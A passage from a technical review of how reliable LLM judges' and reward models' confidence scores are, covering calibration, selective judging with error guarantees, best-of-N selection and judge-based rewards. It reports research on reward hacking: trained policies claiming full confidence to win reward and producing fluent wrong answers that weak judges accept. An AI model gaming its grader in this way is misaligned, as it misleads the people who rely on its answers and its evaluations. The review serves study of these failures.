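Yet the benchmark uses the judge's probabilities to measure how much better one answer is than another. Each question has one answer in each of six tutoring styles, which makes 15 pairs. Puech and colleagues fit a Bradley–Terry score to each answer from the 15 probabilities, and divide the gaps between scores by 8 to put them on a common scale. They then evaluate a personalisation algorithm by adding up how far the answers it shows score below the best one. A poor choice is meant to count for less when the student barely distinguishes between the styles.

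The 204 labels don't test whether a wider margin means a better answer, and the judge's own votes give some reason to doubt it. In about 40% of pairs, all 16 votes favoured the same answer, so a mild but consistent preference and an overwhelming one both get a probability of 0.9. The log-odds also depended on which answer was shown first. The correlation between the two orders was only 0.65 to 0.72, although averaging them should remove some of this noise. The benchmark's main conclusion may not depend on the exact margins, since the same algorithm ranked first when a different judge supplied the probabilities.

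People's own strength ratings also predict agreement. Several annotators rated each pair in HelpSteer3 from −3 to +3, without a zero. Khorasani and colleagues hid one annotator's rating at a time, kept the pair if at least two others remained and all of them preferred the same response, and checked whether the hidden annotator preferred it too. One part of the dataset supplied 7,165 hidden ratings:

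| Average strength of the other ratings | Hidden ratings | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

Khorasani and colleagues caution that the rates apply only when the other annotators agree with each other. The rates don't establish that the steps on the rating scale are equal or that strength works as a calibrated probability. The audit also doesn't show whether a gap in quality is large in itself or only large relative to the noise. It involved no grader, so it tests the labels a grader might learn from, not the grader's confidence.

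It is also hard to believe that human annotators agreed perfectly in 3,929 ratings. Someone may have already removed pairs with widely differing ratings. If no two ratings of a pair could be more than two steps apart, a −1 could appear alongside a +1 but not alongside a +2. Disagreement would then be possible only in the weakest group, which is the pattern in the table. This is a guess, but if it is right, the filter produced much of the link between strength and agreement.

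### Scores that order better than they measure

A more direct test compares a grader's scores with trusted ratings of the same answers. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, reanalysed a public sample of 480 responses that two OpenAI models had scored between 0 and 1. The small GPT-4.1-nano was the judge, and the much stronger GPT-5 supplied the reference scores. Because no people scored the responses, the test measures only how well the small model reproduces GPT-5's scores.

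The correlation between GPT-4.1-nano's scores and GPT-5's was 0.39. GPT-4.1-nano gave 61% of the responses exactly 0.85, which left little room to show degrees of quality. Its scores predicted GPT-5's slightly less accurately than guessing GPT-5's average every time.

Sood then formed 111,400 pairs from the same responses, leaving out pairs in which GPT-5 gave both responses the same score. When GPT-4.1-nano scored the two responses differently, it favoured the same one as GPT-5 in 73.6% of cases. Sood concludes that the judge is better at comparing responses than at measuring them, and recommends using it to estimate how often one model beats another rather than to estimate each model's average score.

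The contrast between 0.39 and 73.6% is weaker than it looks. If two sets of scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, they put a random pair in the same order with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

A correlation of r = 0.39 predicts 63% agreement. The 73.6% figure excludes pairs the judge scored as ties, roughly 40% of the total. Counting each tie as half right lowers agreement to 64.1%, close to the prediction, so the two results describe much the same relationship on different scales. Sood treats the figures as descriptive because most pairs combine answers to different prompts and each response appears in hundreds of pairs.

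A smaller set of 49 comparisons on the same prompts is more useful for judging whether margins show amounts. Each comparison pits the original model against one of three alternatives:

| Alternative model | Pairs | Pairs without a tie | Judge right on these | Average gap, judge | Average gap, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the original | 14 | 2 | 0 | −0.018 | 0.004 |
| Different prompt | 15 | 6 | 4 | 0.007 | −0.087 |
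| Deliberately unhelpful | 20 | 18 | 18 | 0.543 | 0.645 |

The judge was right on 22 of the 26 pairs without a tie, but 18 of those 22 involved the deliberately unhelpful model. It was right on only four of the other eight. When the judge's average gap was very large, so was GPT-5's. The two small gaps had the opposite sign to GPT-5's, so they didn't even indicate which model was better.

A developer can convert such gaps into probabilities of winning. On Sood's fitted curve, a gap of 0.1 corresponds to a 60% chance that GPT-5 prefers the same response. A win rate built from these probabilities is easier to interpret than an average score, but it can't distinguish a narrow win from a decisive one. Sood notes that it is therefore not enough for deciding whether a gain in quality is worth its cost.

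### Probabilities that don't add up

If margins measured how much better one answer is than another, they would have to add up. When A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 2, A should beat C by 3. The corresponding probabilities are 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95. If a judge gives A only a 0.60 probability of beating C, that contradicts its other two probabilities, and we can detect this without human labels.

Reward models always pass this test because they subtract one fixed score from another. Their margins are therefore consistent, but a margin of 3 doesn't necessarily mean three times the difference in quality that a margin of 1 does. An LLM judge can fail the test because it evaluates each pair separately.

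*Who can we trust?* (2026) tested eight open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters as judges of summaries from SummEval, which has 16 summaries for each of 100 news articles. Each model compared every pair in both orders. The researchers then ranked each article's summaries twice, once by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the judge's probabilities and once by fitting them to the winners alone, so that a win at 0.51 counted the same as a win at 0.99.

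For six of the eight judges, rankings based only on winners agreed slightly better with human ratings than rankings based on the judge's probabilities. The two methods would have produced the same ranking if each judge's probabilities came from a single set of scores. The largest overall difference was for a DeepSeek model, with correlations of 0.361 from winners and 0.332 from probabilities. On coherence alone, the correlations for Qwen2.5-7B were 0.514 and 0.448. For most of these judges, the size of a preference therefore added more noise than information.

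When the researchers pooled all eight judges, using the probabilities worked better (0.494 against 0.473). The probabilities do seem to contain some information about how far apart the summaries are, which becomes useful once the judges' errors average out. All eight are small models from before 2025, and a stronger judge may be more consistent.

The study also counted cycles, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. When judges compared chat replies on how engaging they were, the average cycle rate was 44%. That dataset has six replies per conversation, which form 20 groups of three, and at most eight of those groups (40%) can be cycles if each pair has one winner. The count therefore probably includes pairs on which the judge's choice depended on the order of the replies, so it mixes position bias with inconsistency between pairs. Cycles also don't fully explain when the probabilities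 are unhelpful. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model had many cycles on coherence, yet its probabilities gave a better ranking than its choices of winner did.

To combine judges, the study proposes BT-sigma, which gives each judge k its own scale σₖ:

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)/σₖ))

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the two summaries' scores, which are the same for all judges. The method estimates the scores and scales together, without human labels. A judge whose probabilities follow the scores only weakly gets a large σₖ and has less influence on the ranking. The method beat simple pooling on both the summaries and the chat replies, and the estimated scales matched the judges' cycle rates well.

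The method still doesn't turn margins into amounts of quality. An accurate but cautious judge gives probabilities close to 0.5, so it also gets a large σₖ, and the method can't distinguish it from an unreliable judge. If most of the judges share a preference for some irrelevant feature, the shared scores will include that preference too.

### A taste for confident wording

One such feature is how confident an answer sounds, which is easy to confuse with the grader's confidence in its own verdict. A grader that gives answers extra score for sounding sure could favor the more assertive of two answers every time, even if the margin between them is small.

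Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, directly measured reward models' preference for responses that state high confidence. They took pairs of responses from RewardBench and added a prompt asking for a confidence score from 0 to 10. They then gave each response a random score, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low. In two of the tests, the paired responses were identical except for the confidence score.

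Both reward models in the main test, ArmoRM and a DPO-trained Tulu 2, consistently preferred the copy of a response with a high confidence score, whether the response was the better or the worse one in its original pair. In another test, the worse response had a high confidence score and the better one a low score, and the reward models chose the worse response much more often than without the scores.

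The result for the worse responses is more troubling. A high confidence score makes a right answer more useful, which is a good reason to grade it higher, but it makes a wrong answer more misleading. Worse responses in RewardBench aren't always wrong, but many contain errors. The margin between two copies of a wrong answer can therefore favour the more harmful one. Anthropic's 2022 reward models made a similar mistake by scoring polished but incorrect answers above admissions of ignorance. Length can also raise scores without raising quality, as in the experiments with flipped labels.

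Leng and colleagues propose two corrections. One fine-tunes the reward model on four versions of each pair, with high and low confidence attached to both responses. Write R for the reward model's score, c for the better response and w for the worse one. The loss is

−ln σ(R(c, high) − R(c, low)) − ln σ(R(w, low) − R(w, high))

where σ is again the logistic function. This trains the reward model to prefer high confidence on better responses and low confidence on worse ones, and needs no labels beyond the original preferences.

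The other correction leaves the reward model alone. During reinforcement learning, it removes the stated confidence from the response, scores what remains, and compares that score r with a running average r̄ of recent scores. With the stated confidence s rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the language model receives

r + 2(r − r̄)(s − 0.5)

Suppose the running average is 1. A response with a score of 2 receives a reward of 2.8 if its stated confidence is 90% and 1.2 if it is 10%. A response with a score of 0 receives −0.8 at 90% and 0.8 at 10%, so stating high confidence lowers its reward.

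Leng and colleagues tested both corrections by training 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, when the model answered without reasoning first. ECE and AUROC are calculated here from the confidence the trained model states in its own answers.

| Training | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.208 | 0.589 | 71.8% |
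| Ordinary rewards, no prompts asking for confidence | 0.173 | 0.582 | 76.4% |
| Ordinary rewards, some prompts asking for confidence | 0.222 | 0.511 | 77.5% |
| Same prompts, fine-tuned reward model | 0.121 | 0.557 | 77.1% |
| Same prompts, adjusted rewards | 0.046 | 0.584 | 77.0% |

The third row shows what happens when a language model can exploit this preference. The model was wrong on 22.5% of questions and had an ECE of 0.222, so it must have claimed nearly 100% confidence almost every time. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the same model was wrong on 89.5% of questions when it answered directly. Its ECE was 0.895, which means it claimed full confidence on every answer.

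Leng and colleagues also report that ordinary reinforcement learning, without prompts asking for confidence, makes calibration worse. Their Llama results don't support this well, since expected calibration error fell in nine of 12 tests, often because accuracy rose. The evidence against the reward model is much stronger when training lets the language model earn reward for its stated confidence.

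Both corrections reduced calibration error on CommonsenseQA, but neither improved AUROC over the starting model. The trained models stated lower confidence overall, but their confidence was no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The adjusted reward is also not a proper scoring rule. Because it changes linearly with s, stating 100% confidence maximises the reward even when the expected score is only slightly above average. An above-average score doesn't mean the answer is correct, since scores on easy and hard prompts may not be comparable.

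### Readings that survive

A grader's confidence can reasonably be used to estimate how likely people are to agree with its verdict, if someone has checked it against those people's choices. Judges trained on preference distributions are trained explicitly to predict this likelihood. Using confidence as the probability that a verdict is correct requires a separate check against known answers, because a wrong answer can win by a wide margin if it is fluent or boastful.

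Confidence is only a rough measure of how much better one answer is than another. A huge margin between two answers to the same prompt may well indicate a large difference in quality, as it did for the deliberately unhelpful model, but it could also come from a trivial flaw that everyone notices. There is no good reason to think that a margin of 3 on one prompt means more improvement than a margin of 2 on another.

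A developer who needs to know how much better one answer is than another could test whether wider margins mean larger gaps in quality by showing people two pairs of answers and asking which pair has the larger gap. If people usually choose the pair with the grader's wider margin, the margins rank the gaps correctly for that kind of material. The test should include pairs with trivial but obvious flaws and pairs with large trade-offs, since a wider margin is most likely to be a poor guide to the gap in those cases. Chittepu and colleagues' comparisons between gaps don't answer the question, because they came from language models' scores and not from people.

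## Confidence used to accept, escalate or select

In selective judging, developers accept verdicts whose confidence is above a threshold and send the rest to a stronger judge or a person. The method relies more on discrimination than on calibration, because developers can set the threshold by counting errors on labelled pairs.

### A threshold with a guarantee

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a way to choose the confidence threshold so that accepted verdicts agree with people at a rate the developer sets in advance. The developer picks α, the highest acceptable rate of disagreement among accepted verdicts, and δ, the acceptable probability of missing that target. The developer also needs a calibration set, a sample of pairs with human labels.

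The developer then tests a list of thresholds in a fixed order, starting with the strictest. At each one, n calibration pairs have enough confidence to be accepted, and the judge disagrees with people on k of them. The observed rate k/n may be low by luck, so the test uses an upper bound instead. This is the largest true disagreement rate R for which

P(Bin(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ

where Bin(n, R) is the number of disagreements in n pairs if each has probability R. A threshold passes if its upper bound is at most α. The developer stops at the first failure and uses the last threshold that passed.

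Testing many thresholds would normally raise the chance that a bad one passes by luck, but the fixed order prevents this. The developer can end up with a threshold whose true disagreement rate is above α only if the first such threshold on the list passes its test, and the probability of that is at most δ.

Suppose a developer has 100 labelled pairs, wants 80% agreement and sets δ to 0.1. The counts below are invented.

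| Lowest confidence accepted | Pairs accepted | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 0 | 0% | 10.9% | pass |
| 0.90 | 40 | 3 | 7.5% | 15.9% | pass |
| 0.80 | 60 | 7 | 11.7% | 18.8% | pass |
| 0.70 | 80 | 14 | 17.5% | 24.2% | fail |
| Any | 100 | 25 | 25% | | not tested |

The developer accepts the 60% of verdicts that have a confidence of at least 0.80. With a threshold of 0.70, the observed rate is also below 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be 24%.

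With these 100 labels, no threshold can guarantee 90% agreement. The 20 most confident verdicts include no disagreements, but the upper bound on their disagreement rate is still above 10%. Bringing it below 10% takes at least 22 pairs with no disagreements. Because small samples give high bounds, the list of thresholds should start at one that accepts a reasonable number of pairs.

The developer can send the undecided pairs to a stronger judge and set its threshold in the same way, using only the calibration pairs that the cheaper judge left undecided. The developer splits δ equally among the judges. With two judges, each gets 0.05, which makes both tests stricter. The cheaper judge's threshold of 0.80 now fails because its upper bound rises to just over 20%, so the judge can accept only the 40 pairs at 0.90.

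### Simulated annotators

The better the confidence signal separates right verdicts from wrong ones, the more verdicts pass. Jung and colleagues propose a signal called simulated annotators. They put five examples of one annotator's choices in the prompt and record the judge's token probabilities for the new pair. They repeat this with examples from four other annotators and average the probabilities. Confidence is low if the five simulated annotators disagree. When a dataset has only one label per pair, they use five different sets of examples instead.

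The table shows results for GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval, where the labels record which of two chat answers most people preferred.

| Confidence signal | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 0.215 | 0.550 |
| Token probability | 0.217 | 0.642 |
| Five prompts, examples with random labels | 0.113 | 0.705 |
| Simulated annotators | 0.095 | 0.723 |

Most of the gain here came from averaging over different prompts rather than from imitating particular people, since examples with random labels did nearly as well as those with real ones. Real labels mattered more on TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts, where the AUROC was 0.731 for token probability, 0.734 with random labels and 0.755 with real ones.

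The full test used a cascade of three judges: Mistral 7B, then GPT-3.5, then GPT-4-turbo. It used 500 calibration pairs from Chatbot Arena, with a target of 85% agreement and δ set to 0.1, and was repeated over 1,000 random splits of the data.

| Method | Verdicts accepted | Runs that reached 85% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, every verdict | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, confidence of at least 0.85 | 95.2% | 0.1% |
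| GPT-4, threshold set by the observed rate | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Cascade, thresholds set by the upper bound | 63.2% | 91.0% |

Taking GPT-4's confidence at face value almost never met the target. Using the observed rate met it about half the time, as expected from a method with no margin for chance variation. The cascade met the target as guaranteed, and GPT-4 produced only 17.5% of the verdicts the cascade accepted.

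With five simulated annotators, the cascade cost 2.85 times as much in OpenAI fees as running GPT-4 once on every pair. With one, it cost 0.66 times as much, accepted 60.9% of verdicts and reached the target in 90.3% of runs. The four extra annotators therefore raised the share of verdicts accepted by about two percentage points but more than quadrupled the cost. At a target of 80%, the single-annotator cascade accepted 77.6% of verdicts for 22% of the cost of GPT-4. These costs exclude paying people to grade the remaining pairs.

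### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is that accepted verdicts will agree with the kind of labels in the calibration set, on similar pairs. On Chatbot Arena, the labels are users' votes, so the guarantee covers agreement with voters, not correctness. The promised rate is an average over all accepted pairs, so it can be met even if verdicts are often wrong on one kind of response, such as those from the overvalued Gemma model.

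Jung and colleagues calibrated the method on responses from some chat models and tested it on responses from others. It still reached 85% agreement in 91.0% of runs, although coverage fell to 55.4%. This is reassuring for developers who want to grade a new model. But the prompts and voters still came from the same website, and training a model against the judge could change the responses much more than switching chat models does.

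People also agreed more on the pairs the cascade accepted. When several people labelled each pair, the majority's average share was 90% on accepted pairs and 82% on the rest. Abstaining when people disagree is sensible, but a win rate calculated only from accepted verdicts leaves out many close calls, so a model that wins the clear comparisons and loses the close ones would look better than it is.

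### When confidence and agreement don't rise together

Jung and colleagues assume that disagreement tends to fall as confidence rises. If five of the 20 most confident verdicts in the worked example had been wrong, the first threshold would have failed and the developer could have accepted nothing, even if the next 40 verdicts were all correct. Skipping the failed threshold to test the next one would create another chance to pass by luck, and the argument for the guarantee would no longer hold.

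Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, found that the assumption that a judge's agreement with people rises steadily with its confidence does fail in practice. It failed for GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, whether confidence was measured by token probability or by simulated annotators. It also failed for Llama 3 8B on Chatbot Arena when confidence was measured by simulated annotators.

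They propose training a small neural network to produce the confidence. Its inputs are the judge's probabilities for the same pair under many combinations of example choices. It learns from pairs of verdicts, one that agreed with people and one that didn't. If c₁ is the confidence of the verdict that agreed and c₀ that of the one that didn't, the loss is

ln(1 + e^(−(c₁ − c₀ − γ)/0.1))

which is small only if c₁ exceeds c₀ by more than a required gap γ. A wide gap is hard to achieve on noisy data, while a narrow one gives weaker assurance that the order will hold for new verdicts. The method therefore adjusts γ during training, with a penalty that grows as γ shrinks or the network's weights get larger.

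The table gives AUROCs for Mistral 7B.

| Confidence signal | AlpacaEval | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.563 | 0.523 | 0.650 | 0.580 |
| Token probability | 0.580 | 0.526 | 0.665 | 0.581 |
| Simulated annotators | 0.582 | 0.600 | 0.677 | 0.599 |
| Trained network | 0.667 | 0.681 | 0.713 | 0.641 |

The improvement was consistent and just as large for bigger judges. On HH-RLHF, the AUROC for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 rose from 0.554 with token probability to 0.713 with the network. But the network needs about 3,000 additional training examples per dataset, while the other signals need few or none. It also takes a lot of compute to run, because five annotators with five examples each give 155 possible combinations, and the judge has to grade every new pair under each of them.

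Jin and colleagues then used both signals in a cascade of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 72B and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B, again aiming for 85% agreement in at least 90% of runs.

| Dataset | Accepted, simulated annotators | Runs on target | Accepted, trained network | Runs on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 34.1% | 90.8% | 38.4% | 94.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 51.8% | 90.2% | 56.4% | 92.7% |
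| TL;DR | 45.8% | 73.6% | 47.6% | 79.2% |
| HH-RLHF | 31.0% | 46.9% | 36.9% | 51.6% |

The network did better on all four datasets, but on TL;DR and HH-RLHF it still fell well short of 90%.

The broken assumption alone probably doesn't explain these shortfalls. If the developer stops at the first failed threshold, a dip in agreement at high confidence should reduce coverage without breaking the guarantee. Yet with token probabilities on HH-RLHF, the cascade accepted 58.6% of verdicts and missed the target in all 1,000 runs. The calibration pairs may have differed from the test pairs, or the procedure may have continued past failed thresholds, but these are guesses.

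### Spending more on doubtful verdicts

A confident verdict can depend entirely on which response comes first. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, have the judge grade each pair in both orders and average the two probabilities it gives to the same response. They convert this average p into a measure of uncertainty based on entropy, which in its usual form is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

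The uncertainty is 0 if p is 0 or 1, and it is highest, at 1, if p is 0.5. Suppose a judge gives a probability of 0.95 to whichever response it sees first. Response A gets 0.95 in one order and 0.05 in the other, so the average, p, is 0.5 and the uncertainty is 1, although the judge was confident both times.

*SCOPE* lets the developer choose an acceptable error rate, such as at most 10% wrong decisions among those accepted, and uses labelled pairs to find how much uncertainty it can allow. The bound holds if the labelled pairs and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistics. The method requires two runs per pair. In tests with a 10% limit, the error rate was 9.7% to 9.9%, and the method accepted up to 2.4 times as many verdicts as simpler baselines. An error rate this close to the limit leaves little of the allowance unused, but a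 slight change in the data could push errors above the limit.

The same judge can also reason longer about the pairs on which its confidence is low. In *CAMEL*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to name a winner immediately, "A" or "B". If the margin between the two log probabilities is at least 5, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.993, that verdict is final. Otherwise the model writes a short reflection and gives a second verdict.

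During training, they forced the first verdict to be "A" in one copy of each example and "B" in the other, and rewarded only the final verdict. This was meant to stop the model from just repeating its first verdict. Forcing the verdicts seems to have added little overall, since a version trained without forced verdicts averaged 82.7% accuracy when it reflected on every pair, compared with 82.9% for the version trained with them.

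| When CAMEL reflects | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 90.5% | 74.8% | 65.2% | 76.8% |
| When the margin is below 5 | 92.4% | 81.9% | 69.1% | 81.1% |
| Always | 92.8% | 84.2% | 71.6% | 82.9% |

CAMEL's selective reflection captured about 70% of the gain from reflecting on every pair. Accuracy rose fastest with the first few reflections, which were on the least certain pairs, so the margin helps identify the pairs that benefit from reflection. Without reflection, CAMEL generates one token per pair. RM-R1, a 32-billion-parameter judge that always reasons, generates about 900 per pair on RewardBench and about 1,100 on RM-Bench. With the margin threshold at 5, CAMEL was more accurate than RM-R1 on both benchmarks and used far fewer tokens.

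CAMEL's token probabilities are probably informative, unlike the saturated ones described earlier, because CAMEL picks a winner before writing any reasoning. It never abstains, so its coverage is 100%, but it has no guarantee on its error rate.

### Choosing the best of several responses

In best-of-N, the judge has to find the best of several responses to the same prompt. Flipped labels can make a reward model useless for this, but a judge that seems sound can also do badly. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score, from 0 to 100, four responses to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, then compared its scores with the dataset's reference scores.

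The main measure is recovery, the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the judge achieves:

recovery = (judge's pick − random pick) / (best response − random pick)

where each term is an average reference score. Suppose the four responses have reference scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random pick averages 0.74, and the best pick scores 0.90. If the judge gives all four the same score, its choice is random and its recovery is zero.

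GPT-5's scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would consider acceptable. But recovery was only 21.0%, and GPT-5 picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Most of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing a response. Some prompts had low scores for all four responses, and the judge and the reference scores tended to agree on which prompts those were. Within a prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. The published figures therefore imply a correlation of about 0.53 between prompt averages, and the overall correlation splits into two parts:

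0.53 × √(0.74 × 0.81) + 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19) ≈ 0.41 + 0.06

Only 0.06 of the 0.47 reflects any ability to tell apart responses to the same prompt.

Coarse scores made the problem worse. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values, and two responses to the same prompt tied in 67% of comparisons. Landesberg also rounded the scores to a 20-step scale, found that recovery hardly changed, and concluded that coarseness isn't the whole explanation. That may be right, but the rounding test is weak evidence for it, because the scores already had only about 20 values.

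Direct comparison worked much better. On 7,000 pairs, GPT-5 either scored the two responses separately or saw both and named the better one.

| Method | Ties | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 61.2% |

When separate scoring gave two responses the same score but their reference scores differed, direct comparison picked the better one 78.5% of the time. So the judge could often detect differences that its separate scores did not show. The pairwise results are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful response. Choosing between two responses is also easier than choosing among four, where direct comparison improved results less consistently.

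Landesberg also compared three confidence signals on 490 pairs: a self-rating from 1 to 5, token probabilities, and a stated probability that A is better. The stated probability had an average calibration error of 0.12, compared with 0.27 for token probabilities. This fits the advantage Hsiao found for stated confidence, but recalibration might have closed the gap.

### Keeping weak judges on a panel

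Developers who use several judges often keep the most accurate ones and drop the rest. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) argues that developers who have labels for calibration should keep the weak judges too. Each judge's vote gets a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the judge's accuracy. A judge that is right 70% of the time has a weight of 0.85. One that is right 30% of the time has a weight of −0.85, so its vote counts in reverse and is just as informative. Only a judge that is right exactly 50% of the time contributes nothing, because its weight is zero.

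An extra judge can never increase the expected log loss if we know exactly how votes relate to correct answers. With limited data, an extra judge could increase it, so Li tested whether this happens on four benchmarks, using half of each for calibration. The table shows log loss after recalibration.

| Benchmark | Judges | Best five | All judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 38 | 0.019 | 0.016 |
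| RewardBench | 104 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| RewardBench 2 | 174 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| LLMBar | 53 | 0.014 | 0.012 |

The full panel had the lower loss every time. Without recalibration, dropping weak judges sometimes improved the results, so the full panel's benefit depends on having labels. Li suggests that weak judges help because their disagreement marks difficult pairs.

The losses are suspiciously low. A panel would get a loss of 0.016 by giving the right answer a probability of 98.4% on every pair, yet the best judge in Tian and colleagues' tests was right on only 77% of JudgeBench. Combining judges helps, but probably not that much. The data could contain a leak. If the files usually list the better response first, for example, a recalibration map could learn to favour the first response regardless of the judges' verdicts. The comparison would then be poor evidence about weak judges. Even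 if the result holds up, running 38 judges instead of five is a lot of extra computation for a 0.003 reduction in log loss.

### Reusing a recalibration map

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tested whether a recalibration map fitted on one task works on others. It used eight kinds of task, including mathematics, coding, summaries and reading comprehension. Judges read one answer at a time and stated the probability that it was correct. The table covers eight small judges and 448 transfers from one task to another. The last column gives the share of transfers in which the map made the Brier score worse.

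| Recalibration map | Brier score | Made worse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.414 | |
| Platt scaling, fitted on another task | 0.362 | 34% |
| Temperature, fitted on another task | 0.267 | 13% |
| Temperature, fitted on all other tasks | 0.251 | 17% |
| Temperature, fitted on 16 labels from the new task | 0.243 | 9% |

Sixteen labels from the new task gave the best result. Platt scaling probably transfers badly because its added constant reflects how often answers were correct on the old task.

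But a judge that always reports 50% has a Brier score of 0.25, so temperature scaling repaired these judges mostly by pulling their confidence towards 50%. This removed the harm but did not make their confidence informative. Calibration fitted on another task could do more harm to better judges. For four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling from another task worsened the Brier score in 55% of transfers, while Platt scaling with 16 labels from the new task improved it from 0.299 to about 0.181. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the same pattern, but it was only one judge.

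Afrin and Shihab show that comparing the rate of correct answers on two tasks can be a misleading way to predict whether a calibration map fitted on one will fail on the other. For example, a judge might report 25% confidence on half of the answers and 75% on the other half. Those percentages could be exactly right on one task and reversed on another, so that answers given 25% are correct 75% of the time. Half of all answers would be correct on both tasks, but the calibration error would be 0 on the first and 0.5 on the second. In the experiments, the gap between the two tasks' rates of correct answers had a correlation of 0.25 with the change in Brier score, and 0.09 when the answers came from a different model. Neither correlation was clearly different from zero.

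A better Brier score doesn't guarantee better decisions either. When the judges accepted answers with a confidence of at least 0.5, Platt scaling fitted on the other tasks cut the share they accepted from 74% to 37% and raised the average loss from their decisions. The scaling had pushed many scores below the threshold, which was still 0.5. A developer who moves a judge to a new task should therefore reset the threshold using labels from that task. Guaranteeing 90% agreement takes more labels than the 16 used to fit a temperature.

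## A judge's probability as the reward in reinforcement learning

A judge's confidence has to be more reliable when it is used for training than when it is used only for measurement, because training changes the answers the judge has to score. If the judge assigns a high probability of being correct to some kind of wrong answer, the policy (the language model being trained) will learn to write more answers of that kind.

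A judge can lose its calibration this way without changing. Suppose a judge gives each of 100 answers either a 0.9 or a 0 probability of being correct. The counts below are invented.

| | Right, scored 0.9 | Wrong, scored 0.9 | Wrong, scored 0 | Accuracy of answers scored 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54 | 6 | 40 | 90% |
| After training | 54 | 46 | 0 | 54% |

Before the policy is trained, the judge is perfectly calibrated. But the six fluent mistakes get the same reward as the right answers, so training only pushes the policy away from the 40 obvious mistakes. On problems the policy can't solve, the easiest way to avoid an obvious mistake is to make a fluent one. The average reward rises from 0.54 to 0.90 while accuracy stays at 54%, and the ECE rises from 0 to 0.36. Training the judge with a proper scoring rule wouldn't prevent this, because the rule only makes the judge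 accurate on answers like those in its training data.

### Judges that accepted more and more wrong answers

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K's school maths problems, with a judge's probability that the answer was correct as the reward. The judges were open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Wang gave each judge a problem and a solution, without the reference answer, and asked whether the final answer was correct. Wang then converted the gap between the "Yes" and "No" token scores into a probability with Platt scaling, fitted on answers the Qwen2.5 models wrote before reinforcement learning.

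For each judge and policy, Wang set a threshold that 80% of the right answers passed at the start, then counted how many wrong answers passed it. The table shows five of the 12 combinations, with the policy's accuracy on 200 held-out problems.

| Judge | Policy | Judge's AUROC at start | Wrong answers accepted, start | Steps 101–150 | Policy accuracy, start | Step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
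| OLMo 2 1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 33% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 33% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 33% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 33% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 22% | 54% | 61% | 61% |

Under the weakest judges, almost every wrong answer passed by the end of training, and the policy got much worse at maths. Under the best judge, about half of the wrong answers passed and accuracy stayed flat. One wrong answer sets up the problem correctly and gets every intermediate step right, but then adds 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge gave it a probability of 0.82.

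Wang also trained both policies with the reference answers as the reward. The larger policy gained about five points, so the judges caused its lack of progress when they provided the reward. The smaller policy gained only about two points, which could be chance. Its flat accuracy is therefore weak evidence of a problem with the judge, but its collapse to 2% is stronger evidence, because no similar collapse occurred with the reference answers.

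Judges with a higher AUROC at the start tended to show a smaller rise in their acceptance of wrong answers by late in training (rank correlation −0.69). Wang had recalibrated all the judges in the same way, so differences in initial calibration probably don't explain this. Wang trained very small policies and left out the penalty for moving away from the starting policy that most developers would include.

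### Overoptimisation

Training against Wang's judges hardly helped even at first, whereas in earlier work on reward models it usually helped for a while and then did harm, a pattern researchers call overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. They used the gold model to label training data for smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a small reward model and scored the results with the gold one.

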